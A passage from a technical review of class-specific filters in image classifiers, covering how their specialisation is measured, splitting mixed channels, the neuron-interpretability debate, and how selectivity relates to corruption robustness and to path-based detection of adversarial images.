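Removing all the filters assigned to an animal barely reduced how often an EfficientNet-B0 recognised it. Shorter training may partly explain this, but the architecture must matter too, because AlexNet and VGG-11 came to depend on their assigned filters even on the small datasets.

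Guo and colleagues single out DenseNet-121 on the six animals as a failure, because removal left PICNN with 76.3% and the standard network with only 71.4%. Each DenseNet layer receives the outputs of many earlier layers, and they suspect that this brings too many low-level features into the last one. But the standard network's result is the one that looks odd. The other five standard networks lost at most 0.4 points on this dataset when their random groups were removed, while the standard DenseNet lost 20. It lost almost nothing when only the random groups were kept, so those groups were probably much larger than usual. PICNN lost 15 points with DenseNet, about twice its loss with MobileNetV2 or EfficientNet-B0.

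Own-filters accuracy is not very informative when there are few classes. On the six animals, a standard ResNet-18 reached 76.9% with only its random groups, close to PICNN's 79.8%. Both measures become more informative with more classes. On CIFAR-100, the standard network reached just 3.9% with a random group, while PICNN reached 70.7% with only its own groups and 13.1% with those groups removed.

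### When the scores disagree

No single score is enough to show that filters are specialised. For example, PICNN with Gumbel-Softmax almost matched the version with Bernoulli masks on mutual information and on accuracy using only a class's own filters, but it still had 91.0% accuracy without those filters.

Duplicate filters could produce this result. If two filters both detect cats but only one is in the cat group, the network can still recognise cats after that filter is removed. A person who read only the assigned filters would correctly understand one way the network recognises cats but miss the other.

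The scores can also disagree in the opposite direction. In a VGG-11 on STL-10, PICNN lowered the mutual information score from 0.142 to 0.131, even though the network depended far more on its assigned filters than the standard network did. Removal tests can mislead too, since the barely selective filters in the earlier label leakage example would pass them perfectly. Filters therefore need to do well on both kinds of measure before we can confidently call them class-specific.

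The choice of architecture can matter as much as the training method. Among the six standard networks in the table, the mutual information score on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.091 for AlexNet to 0.208 for MobileNetV2. That difference is more than twice the gain that Liang and colleagues reported for the gate. The standard MobileNetV2 also scored higher than an AlexNet trained with PICNN (0.191).

The published ImageNet scores are unusable because they are far above the maximum for 1,000 classes. Liang and colleagues describe the score in one place as information about the network's predictions. A score based on predicted probabilities would not have this maximum, but it would be a different measure from the one they define. Either way, the scores can't support the claim that the gate made filters more class-specific on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 scores are possible, but the two groups disagree on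 whether the gate raises them.

### Less overlap between classes

In the correlation test, filters for different classes were about half as similar as in a standard network, but Liang and colleagues had fixed the gates by hand. They applied the typical division of filters from 20 networks with learned gates to every class. Networks that learn their own assignment may therefore give less tidy results.

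They also clustered the filter responses of a network with fixed gates, without using the labels. The average responses in each cluster formed almost the same pattern as the gate matrix. This is good evidence that images of each class activate their own group of filters, at least with fixed gates.

Within a group, though, the filters were highly similar. Liang and colleagues explain that the features of a class tend to occur together. Six active cat filters may therefore detect only one or two distinct patterns. Less overlap between classes makes it easier to see which class a filter belongs to, but it doesn't show which features of a cat the network has found.

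### Do the filters respond to the animal itself?

To find out where in an image the filters respond, Liang and colleagues trained two ResNet-152s, one with the gate and one without, on six animal classes. They marked the region that activated the filters and compared it with the animal's true outline. They scored the match by intersection over union, which is the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together.

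They marked the region in three ways. An activation map enlarges one filter's feature map to the size of the image. A gradient map shows which pixels most affect one filter's average response. A class activation map adds up all the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight in the class score. The scores for cats were:

| Region marked by | Standard network | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Activation map of one filter | 0.38 | 0.47 |
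| Gradient map of one filter | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Class activation map of all filters | 0.37 | 0.40 |

The largest gain may partly come from the threshold used in the activation maps, which mark positions where a filter's response is in its top 30% over the whole test set. A filter that responds equally to all six classes therefore marks about 30% of each cat photo. But because cat photos make up about a sixth of the set, a filter that responds only to cats can mark an entire cat photo.

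Liang and colleagues cropped the photos around the animals, so marking the entire photo would give a good score. If a cat fills half of the crop, marking everything scores 0.5, while marking a random 30% scores about 0.23. In that case, a filter that responded to the whole of every cat photo, including the background, would beat the gated network's 0.47.

The class activation maps avoid this problem by marking the top 30% within each map. The gain was only about 0.03 for these maps, as it was for the gradient maps. Liang and colleagues also froze different numbers of layers in the two networks, so even this small gain may not come from the gate alone.

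Guo and colleagues used heat maps from Grad-CAM, which weights each feature map by its effect on the class score. For a few animal photos, the heat map from PICNN's filters for the class sometimes covered more of a cat's body or a horse's head than the map from all the filters. The remaining filters mostly highlighted unimportant regions such as meadow and road. In the standard network and the one with the gate, the choice of filters made little difference to the heat maps.

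These pictures are encouraging, but the filters that highlight the meadow may also be assigned to classes. If one of them is in the group assigned to sheep, the network may recognise sheep partly by the grass around them.

### A cow filter that detects grass

Suppose that 90% of the cow photos in a balanced ten-class dataset show grass, and only 2% of the other photos do. A filter that detects grass and ignores cows would have a class selectivity index of 0.96. Its mutual information with the class "cow" would be 0.22, higher than the average of 0.19 in Guo and colleagues' standard ResNet-18. A filter that detects cows, but misses one in five and fires for 2% of the other photos, would have mutual information of only 0.18.

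If the network relied on the grass filter to recognise cows, removing it would also lower accuracy for cows. The filter would pass every test of class-specificity as long as the test photos had the same backgrounds as the training photos. Photos of cows on a beach could reveal that it detects grass rather than cows. This concern is realistic, because images of white sharks mostly opened a gate for the colour blue in the network of Tissera and colleagues.

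A filter that detects the right object may still explain little. If all the active filters are assigned to the cat class, the path only repeats the network's answer. With ideal class-specific filters, every image labeled as a cat would take much the same path. A path that listed features such as whiskers and pointed ears would be more useful, but filters for those features may also respond to foxes and lynxes, which class-specific training discourages. Class-specific filters can be more helpful for explaining some mistakes. For example, if a truck photo activates the car filters, a person can see that the network confused the truck with a car.

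The mutual information score has the same bias against shared features. Guo and colleagues also tested a method that trains filters to represent object parts and image regions without tying them to classes. Of the four methods they compared in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it had the highest accuracy (95.5%) but the lowest mutual information score (0.067). People might still find its filters just as easy to understand, since a filter for legs could have a clear meaning and serve both horses and dogs.

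Researchers could test readability more directly by showing people the active filters for an image, with example pictures for each filter, while hiding the network's answer. Participants would then predict the answer or judge whether the network had relied on the background. The judgment about the background matters more, because participants could easily predict the answer from the filters' class labels alone.

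### Splitting a mixed channel after training

A network may not need retraining to have clearer channels. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) split channels in a trained network without changing its output. They split only polysemantic channels, meaning those that seem to respond to unrelated things. They leave a channel alone if it serves several dog breeds by detecting a feature the breeds share. Class-specific training tends to discourage both kinds of sharing, although only sharing between unrelated things confuses a reader.

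Their main example is channel 1660 in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which responds to digital clocks and to cauliflowers. The method works as follows:

1. Find channels that matter to at least two classes. A channel matters to a class if it accounts for more than 3% of the layer's contribution to the class score in at least 75% of that class's training images.
2. For each of the two classes, measure how much every channel in the previous layer contributes to the channel in question. If the cosine similarity of the two lists is below 0.5, treat the channel as mixed. For clocks and cauliflowers it was 0.47.
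3. Sort the channel's incoming connections into those that mainly serve the first class, those that mainly serve the second, and the rest.
4. Create three new channels. The first uses the connections for the first class and the rest, the second uses those for the second class and the rest, and the third uses only the rest.
5. Add the first two channels and subtract the third.

If the three sets of connections contribute $A$, $B$ and $S$, the result is

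$$(A+S) + (B+S) - S = A + B + S$$

which is what the original channel computed. For example, a clock photo might give $A = 5$, $B = -0.5$ and $S = 0.5$. The new channels then have values of 5.5, 0 and 0.5, and the total is 5, as before.

Hesse and colleagues averaged the results over all the mixed channels in that layer. On images of either class, the new channel for that class had 114% or 125% of the original activation, depending on the class. The channel for the other class was slightly negative, at −9% or −21%, and the third channel was close to zero. The separation was therefore good but incomplete. When they generated an image to activate the new clock channel as strongly as possible, it still showed faint cauliflower patterns.

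This doesn't reduce accuracy, even with 1,000 classes, whereas PICNN lost three points with 100. But Hesse and colleagues tested only one layer of one network, handled two classes at a time and chose most of the thresholds by hand. They also don't say how many channels counted as mixed. And because the network still computes the same thing, any reliance on grass or other backgrounds remains.

### Are ordinary neurons really mixed?

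The case for retraining or splitting depends partly on how common mixed channels are. Anthropic (2023) gave the usual view that many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated things, citing a neuron in the image network Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, where a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neuron for unrelated concepts. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* still described this as a major obstacle in 2026.

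In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped produce some of the original examples. In the new reading, as summarised in the 2026 news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

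Cammarata reports that almost none of the last-layer neurons in the original Inception v1, an image network, were easy to interpret. After improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% were. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In small networks, one neuron might cover many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for specific cars. Neurons can therefore become more specific without gates or penalties if the network is large enough.

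If this holds for other image networks, class-specific training is less necessary for readable filters than its designers assumed. It would still be useful for tying filters to single classes, because a neuron that covers many kinds of car is easy to understand but doesn't belong to one class. The evidence is limited to versions of one architecture, and Cammarata calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis. The clock-and-cauliflower channel in ResNet-50, a later design than Inception v1, may be a counterexample. But it is only one channel, and clocks and cauliflowers might share some visual pattern too.

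Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that about 7% have two related jobs. The exact figures depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations one includes.

Other work partly supports this. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features learned by sparse autoencoders, separate models that researchers train to untangle activations. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that neurons are predictable and that short descriptions can capture what they do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a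 neuron added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

According to the same news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. The language-model results are also only indirect evidence about image filters, because those models process text and do not sort their inputs into a fixed set of classes.

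Even if each neuron is readable, a decision may involve too many of them to follow. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) counted how many neurons a language model must keep for each token (a word or piece of a word) so that its prediction error rises only slightly. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

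Image classifiers have the same problem on a smaller scale. The critical paths Wang and colleagues found in VGG-16 averaged about 570 channels per image. Few people would read that many one by one, even if each had a clear meaning. Class-specific filters help because a person can read a whole group at once, but with the gate and PICNN this works in only one layer.

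## Do the routes hold steady when images change, and do they expose anomalies?

An unusual route can signal an anomaly only if ordinary images follow the usual routes. Suppose a detector checks which filters a photo of a cat activates. If slight blur is enough to activate different filters, the detector will raise a false alarm whenever the camera is out of focus. The detector will also miss any manipulated photo that activates the usual cat filters.

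Researchers have mostly studied stability and anomaly detection separately. They test stability with corruptions, such as blur, noise and fog, which leave the object recognisable. They test anomaly detectors with adversarial attacks, which are small changes to the pixels, often unnoticeable to a person, that make a network give a wrong answer. Some also use unfamiliar images, which show things the network never learned to classify.

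### Selectivity helps against attacks and hurts under blur

In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos reused the loss term that had lowered accuracy on clean images when it rewarded selectivity. The term makes filters more selective when $\alpha$ is positive and less selective when it is negative. They trained a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 on Tiny ImageNet and a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, with 20 random seeds per setting (five for the ResNet-50). They then tested the networks on Tiny ImageNetC and CIFAR10C, which add 15 and 19 types of corruption, respectively, to the two datasets at several strengths.

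Less selective networks classified corrupted images more accurately. Averaged over all corruptions, the standard ResNet-18 classified 13.5% of the Tiny ImageNetC photos correctly, and the less selective one ($\alpha = -2$) classified 17%. That is about a quarter more, but still poor for a network that gets about half of the clean photos right. Lower selectivity helped with all 15 types of corruption in the ResNet-18, 14 of 15 in the ResNet-50 and 14 of 19 in the ResNet-20.

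On Tiny ImageNet, lower selectivity also improved accuracy on clean photos, which might explain some of the gain. A shorter version of the work, *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), therefore divides accuracy on corrupted photos by accuracy on clean ones. The benefit remained for 12 of 15 corruptions on Tiny ImageNetC and 15 of 19 on CIFAR10C. (The two versions disagree on the count for plain accuracy on CIFAR10C, which is all 19 in the shorter one.)

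As selectivity increased, accuracy on Tiny ImageNetC stayed about the same up to $\alpha = 1$ and fell only beyond that. The ResNet-20 on CIFAR10C lost more accuracy.

The attacks gave the opposite result. Leavitt and Morcos used two attacks that require access to the network's weights. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$, up or down, in whichever direction raises the loss:

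$$x' = x + \epsilon\, \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind and keeps each pixel within a set distance of its original value, here 16/255, or about 6% of the brightness range. Under very weak attacks, the networks with the best accuracy on clean photos still did best, but as the attacks got stronger, the more selective networks did better. This held across all levels of selectivity in the ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. In the ResNet-20, the two most selective versions were exceptions, probably because they were already so inaccurate on clean photos.

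A network can seem robust to such attacks because its gradients are too small or erratic to guide them. Leavitt and Morcos found that this did not fully explain the result, though it may explain part of it. Selectivity also made no difference on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photos that networks often get wrong.

Leavitt and Morcos also tested whether training for robustness changes selectivity. Training on PGD-attacked photos made filters more selective, and stronger attacks had a larger effect. Training with AugMix, which mixes altered copies of each photo, made filters slightly less selective, about as much as $\alpha = -0.1$ or $-0.2$. They conclude that selectivity and robustness affect each other. The evidence that robustness affects selectivity is weaker, since both training methods change much more about a network than its robustness.

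### Why the two effects point in opposite directions

This is partly because the outputs of less selective networks are more sensitive to small pixel changes. An attacker can exploit that sensitivity, but random noise mostly doesn't change the pixels in the most damaging direction.

Leavitt and Morcos also measured each filter's sensitivity, meaning how strongly a small change in the pixels could affect it, and divided the standard deviation across images by the mean. A filter with sensitivities of 2, 2, 2 and 2 on four images scores 0, while one with 1, 1, 1 and 5 has the same mean but scores 0.87. Filter sensitivity varied more across images in selective networks, so an attacker could not reliably disturb many filters at once.

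Leavitt and Morcos also measured dimensionality, the number of independent directions in which a layer's responses vary. They recorded each layer's responses to clean photos and to altered copies, subtracted one set from the other, and used principal component analysis to count how many directions account for 95% of the variation in the differences. In less selective networks, both the responses and the differences spread over more directions. Attacks increased the number of directions in early layers much more than corruptions did.

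Spreading information over many filters can help against noise but hurt against attacks. As a made-up example, suppose one network bases a class score on four filters with a weight of 1 each, and another uses 100 filters with a weight of 0.4 each. A change to the image shifts each filter's output by 0.5 in the first network and by 0.1 in the second, so the total shift has the same size (Euclidean norm) in both.

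| Network | Typical change in score from noise | Change in score from an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 4 filters | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 filters | 0.4 | 4.0 |

Noise raises some filters' responses and lowers others, so most of its effect cancels out, especially when there are many filters. An attacker shifts all the responses in the harmful direction, so the effects add up.

Leavitt and Morcos did not vary dimensionality separately from selectivity, so dimensionality may accompany the difference in robustness without causing it. They also hesitate to generalise beyond image classifiers of this kind. I would be careful about applying the result to the Class-Specific Gate or PICNN, which specialise one late layer, because selectivity reduced the dimensionality of the responses only in roughly the first half of the ResNet-18.

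### Does a path stay the same?

Accuracy on blurred photos doesn't show whether the same filters stay active. There is a little direct evidence about critical data routing paths, which a search finds by closing as many gates as possible without changing the network's answer. Wang and colleagues grouped the photos of each of 100 ImageNet classes by their paths, and again by the responses of a late layer, then asked people which grouping looked more consistent. People chose the paths 52% of the time and the responses 22%, and saw no difference in the rest. Photos that look alike therefore tend to have similar paths. But rotating one photo of a tench changed its path drastically, and an anomaly detector should ignore rotation.

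A path can also depend on the search as much as on the image. When the search starts from random gates instead of gates of 1, the paths include many more neurons that were inactive in the intact network. To test whether such paths still reflect the photo, Khakzar and colleagues restricted a VGG-16 to one path and generated the image that produced the strongest response. For a photo of figs, with 2% of the neurons left, paths made of the neurons that contribute most to the answer produced an image of the figs. Paths from pruning produced something like noise unless the gates had started at 1.

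In another photo, of a bird, the most important late neuron on the contribution-based paths detected the bird's eye. The most important one on the paths found with gates started at 1 detected feathers, and the ones from the other pruning methods detected something unrelated. These are single examples, but they agree with the counts of inactive neurons. Wang and colleagues' paths are therefore probably meaningful, but only because their search started with all gates at 1.

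One of the two contribution scores is simple to compute. If $a$ is a neuron's output and $\Phi$ the network's response, the score is

$$c = \left| a\, \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial a} \right|$$

which estimates how much the response would change without the neuron. A neuron with an output of 2 and a slope of −0.5 scores 1.

Khakzar and colleagues also proved that these paths have a limited kind of stability. Hold all the neurons outside the path at their current values. Then there is some distance within which no change to the image can switch off a neuron on the path, and the path's response to small changes is linear. The distance is

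$$\hat\epsilon = \min_j \frac{|z_j|}{\|\nabla_x z_j\|}$$

where $z_j$ is neuron $j$'s value before the ReLU and $\nabla_x z_j$ is its gradient with respect to the pixels. A neuron with a value of 0.6 and a gradient of length 3 allows a distance of 0.2, but one with 0.01 and 5 allows only 0.002. The least stable neuron sets the limit for the whole path, so the guaranteed distance may be too small to matter in practice. The proof also doesn't guarantee that the same neurons would have the highest scores for the altered image.

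### Would a retrained network have the same routes?

Networks trained from different random starting weights may divide their filters differently, but there is little evidence on this. In the 20 networks that Liang and colleagues trained with the Class-Specific Gate, each class usually had about six filters to itself. This is weak evidence of stability, because with 64 filters for ten classes and little room for sharing, the average could hardly have been anything else. The result does suggest that training divides the filters fairly evenly, but it doesn't show whether a class's filters detect the same features in each network, or whether the same classes share filters.

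Tangtartharakul and Storrs found a split between living things and objects in networks with experts. This is somewhat better evidence, because the split recurred with different starting weights. For filters tied to classes, one could match filters across several networks by their responses to the same photos, then count how many of a class's filters match filters for the same class in the other networks.

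### Manipulated photos leave their route in the late layers

Wang and colleagues compared the paths of normal and attacked photos. In early layers, an attacked photo of a tabby cat had much the same path as the original. In later layers, its path moved away from the usual tabby path and towards that of the attack's target class, such as a car wheel. When the target was a tiger cat, the change was hard to see because the two classes had such similar paths.

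They used this to build a detector for attacked photos. The gates of all layers in a VGG-16 form a list of about 4,000 numbers, and a classifier learns to tell the lists of normal photos from those of attacked ones. They attacked the photos with a targeted, ten-step form of FGSM. They trained the classifier on one, five or ten ImageNet photos per class and an attacked copy of each, and tested it on one photo per class and its attacked copy.

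Li and colleagues later ran the same test with their own network, whose gates depend on the image and whose training objective encourages class-specific routes. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector rates a random attacked photo as more suspicious than a random normal one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Classifier | Wang, 5 photos per class | Wang, 10 photos | Li, 5 photos | Li, 10 photos |
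|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.894 | 0.904 | 0.941 | 0.953 |
| AdaBoost | 0.905 | 0.910 | 0.931 | 0.940 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.919 | 0.915 | 0.921 | 0.928 |

Li and colleagues highlight the gain of 0.049 with a random forest and ten photos, which is the most favourable comparison in the table. The gain is 0.034 when comparing the best result of each method, and only 0.002 with gradient boosting and five photos. Their figures for the older method are identical to the published ones, so they probably did not rerun it, and any difference in the attack or the test photos could account for some of the gain. Still, all the comparisons favour the network with class-specific routes, and it produces its gates in a single pass, whereas the older method needs 30 gradient steps for each photo.

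Wang and colleagues made the task easier by choosing the target classes at random. They say they left out untargeted attacks because most of these move an image into a similar class, and the paths of similar classes are hard to tell apart. An attacker who only wants the network to be wrong would therefore probably be harder to catch.

Khakzar and colleagues' objection matters less for detecting attacks than for explanation. A detector can work even if the path reflects the photo poorly, as long as normal and attacked photos produce different paths. But a person who looks at the path to find out why the detector flagged a photo might learn something false.

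Ordinary training may already make routes distinct enough for this purpose. *Ptolemy* (2020) describes a detector that merges the important neurons from many correctly classified photos of a class into one class path. In a standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, these class paths differed clearly from each other.

### Does the Class-Specific Gate make attacks easier to detect?

Liang and colleagues expected attacks to stand out more when filters belong to classes, because the late layers would then show more plainly which class the network has in mind. They took a gated and a standard ResNet-20, averaged each feature map after every convolutional layer to one number, and trained a random forest to separate normal photos from attacked ones. Besides FGSM and PGD, they used the CW attack of Carlini and Wagner, which searches for a very small change that still fools the network. They ran each experiment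 five times and averaged the detector's error rates:

| Attack | Training photos per class | Standard network | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 500 | 4.76% | 4.50% |
| FGSM | 1,000 | 4.60% | 3.94% |
| FGSM | 2,000 | 4.15% | 3.84% |
| PGD | 500 | 5.03% | 4.52% |
| PGD | 1,000 | 6.20% | 3.95% |
| PGD | 2,000 | 4.08% | 3.25% |
| CW | 500 | 7.33% | 7.03% |
| CW | 1,000 | 6.76% | 6.18% |
| CW | 2,000 | 6.46% | 5.87% |

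The gated network did better in all nine rows, but the gains are small. The test set had 100 photos per class. If each came with one attacked copy, there were 2,000 test images, and the gated network trained on 2,000 photos per class made about 6 fewer mistakes for FGSM, 17 fewer for PGD and 12 fewer for CW. At an error rate of 4%, chance typically moves the number of mistakes on 2,000 images by about 9 in either direction. Averaging over five runs reduces this variation, though how much depends on whether each run used new photos.

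The standard network's results for PGD show that the averages are still very noisy. Its error rate rose from 5.03% to 6.20% when the training data doubled, then fell to 4.08% when it doubled again. More data should not make a detector worse, so the averages can evidently be off by as much as a percentage point, which is more than any of the gains with 2,000 photos.

The gated network wins in all nine rows, but the rows all seem to come from the same pair of networks, so they are probably not independent. A standard network with different starting weights might have been just as easy to protect. The gate probably helped a little in this pair, but showing that it helps in general would require training several networks of each kind.

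The experiment also doesn't show that the class-specific filters were responsible. The gate acts only on the last convolutional layer, but the detector used all the convolutional layers. Running it on the last one alone would have been a simple check. The main text describes the attacks as targeted at random classes, but the appendix calls them non-targeted, so it is also unclear how hard they were to spot.

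### Attacks without access to the weights

The gate made a much larger difference when Liang and colleagues tried to fool the networks using only their predicted probabilities. One attack changes a single pixel, and the other, a local search, looks for a few pixels that matter. On the standard network, the single-pixel attack succeeded 14% of the time and the local search 15%. On the gated network, both succeeded 2% of the time.

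Liang and colleagues don't give the number of photos. The percentages are round, so it was probably 100 or a multiple of 100, and even with 100, a drop from 14 successes to 2 is unlikely to be chance. But they again tested only one network of each kind, and these networks were several points less accurate on clean photos than those in the main experiments.

Leavitt and Morcos also found selective networks more robust to attack. But the attacks on the gated network are guided by small changes in its probabilities. If gated training makes the network extremely confident, those probabilities hardly move, and the search can fail even when a successful change exists. Liang and colleagues explain the robustness by saying that photos of the same class lie further apart and different classes closer together, but that should make a network easier to fool. They may have swapped the two, and they say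 the idea needs checking. Attacks that use the weights would better test whether the gated network is really harder to fool.

### Attacks and classes that the detector has not seen

Each detector in the gate experiment apparently faced the same kind of attack in training and in testing. A real attacker need not be so considerate. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much this matters in standard networks. Their paths have just one channel per layer, and they find them by trial and error:

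1. Pick one channel at random from each layer.
2. Record these channels' responses to normal training photos of one class, and fit a boundary that encloses most of them.
3. Check how many known anomalies fall outside, with a threshold that lets 95% of normal photos pass.
4. Replace one channel at random, and keep the change if the path now catches more anomalies.

They repeat this to get 21 paths per class, and the paths then vote on every new photo. The next table shows how many attacks the detector caught in a ResNet-44 on CIFAR-10 while flagging 5% of normal photos. JSMA and DeepFool are two more attacks.

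| Attack | Paths chosen with FGSM only | Paths chosen with all five attacks |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% | 100% |
| PGD | 93.4% | 99.5% |
| JSMA | 88.8% | 94.2% |
| CW | 30.9% | 85.0% |
| DeepFool | 30.6% | 84.7% |

Paths chosen with FGSM still worked well against PGD, which is unsurprising because PGD applies FGSM repeatedly. They missed more than two thirds of the CW and DeepFool attacks. Only some of the results support Zhao and colleagues' claim that these paths generalise well to other attacks.

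Attacks are even harder to detect when the attacker knows about the detector. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) designed image changes that fooled both a network and a detector that used the network's inner layers. Liang and colleagues' random forest uses similar information, but they did not test it against such an attacker. Class-specific filters might even make the attack easier, since the gate matrix lists which filters have to look normal.

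Zhao and colleagues say that earlier work on critical paths had not tried to detect unfamiliar images. In the same ResNet-44, their detector caught about 99% of photos from Tiny ImageNet and two collections of scenes, and 91% of photos of house numbers. A simple method based only on the network's confidence caught 30% to 39%. A more comparable method that uses early layers caught 85% to 96%, so using paths improved detection by three to six percentage points.

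These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Zhao and colleagues used photos from Tiny ImageNet to choose the paths, which gave the detector an advantage over the confidence method. They also set the thresholds on normal photos from the test set. Pure random noise was so easy to spot that paths chosen at random often did nearly as well.

Class-specific filters may or may not help here. A photo of a bicycle might activate no class's filters strongly, which would be easy to notice. But Sun's car network treated unfamiliar trucks as cars, so images from an unfamiliar class that resembles a known one may take a normal route. The test collections above mostly don't cover this case, because most of their images look quite unlike the training photos.

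### Most alarms are false when anomalies are rare

Tests of detectors often use about as many attacked photos as normal ones. In use, anomalies are usually rare, and then even a low rate of false alarms produces far more false alarms than true ones. If a share $\pi$ of images are anomalies, and the detector flags a share $t$ of anomalies and a share $f$ of normal images, the share of alarms that are true is

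$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

Take the detector that Zhao and colleagues built for the ResNet-44, which caught 85% of CW attacks. With $t = 0.85$ and $f = 0.05$, it would give these results on 100,000 photos:

| Attacked photos | Caught | False alarms | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 8,500 | 4,500 | 65% |
| 1 in 100 | 850 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 85 | 4,995 | 1.7% |

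With one attack per 1,000 photos, a person who checked every alarm would look at about 59 normal photos for each attacked one. For half of the alarms to be true, the detector could flag only about one normal photo in 1,200.

The gain from the Class-Specific Gate looks modest when attacks are rare. At best, it lowered the error rate for detecting PGD attacks from 4.08% to 3.25%. If these rates apply equally to normal and attacked photos, and one photo in 1,000 is attacked, the share of alarms that are real attacks would rise from 2.3% to 2.9%.

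These estimates also assume that the normal photos are as clean as those in the tests. Wang, Li, Liang, Zhao and their colleagues all used unaltered photos as their normal examples, so none of their detectors was tested on distinguishing an attack from ordinary blur, fog or a tilted camera. These conditions also change a network's responses, and a detector that flags 5% of clean photos may flag a much larger share of foggy ones.
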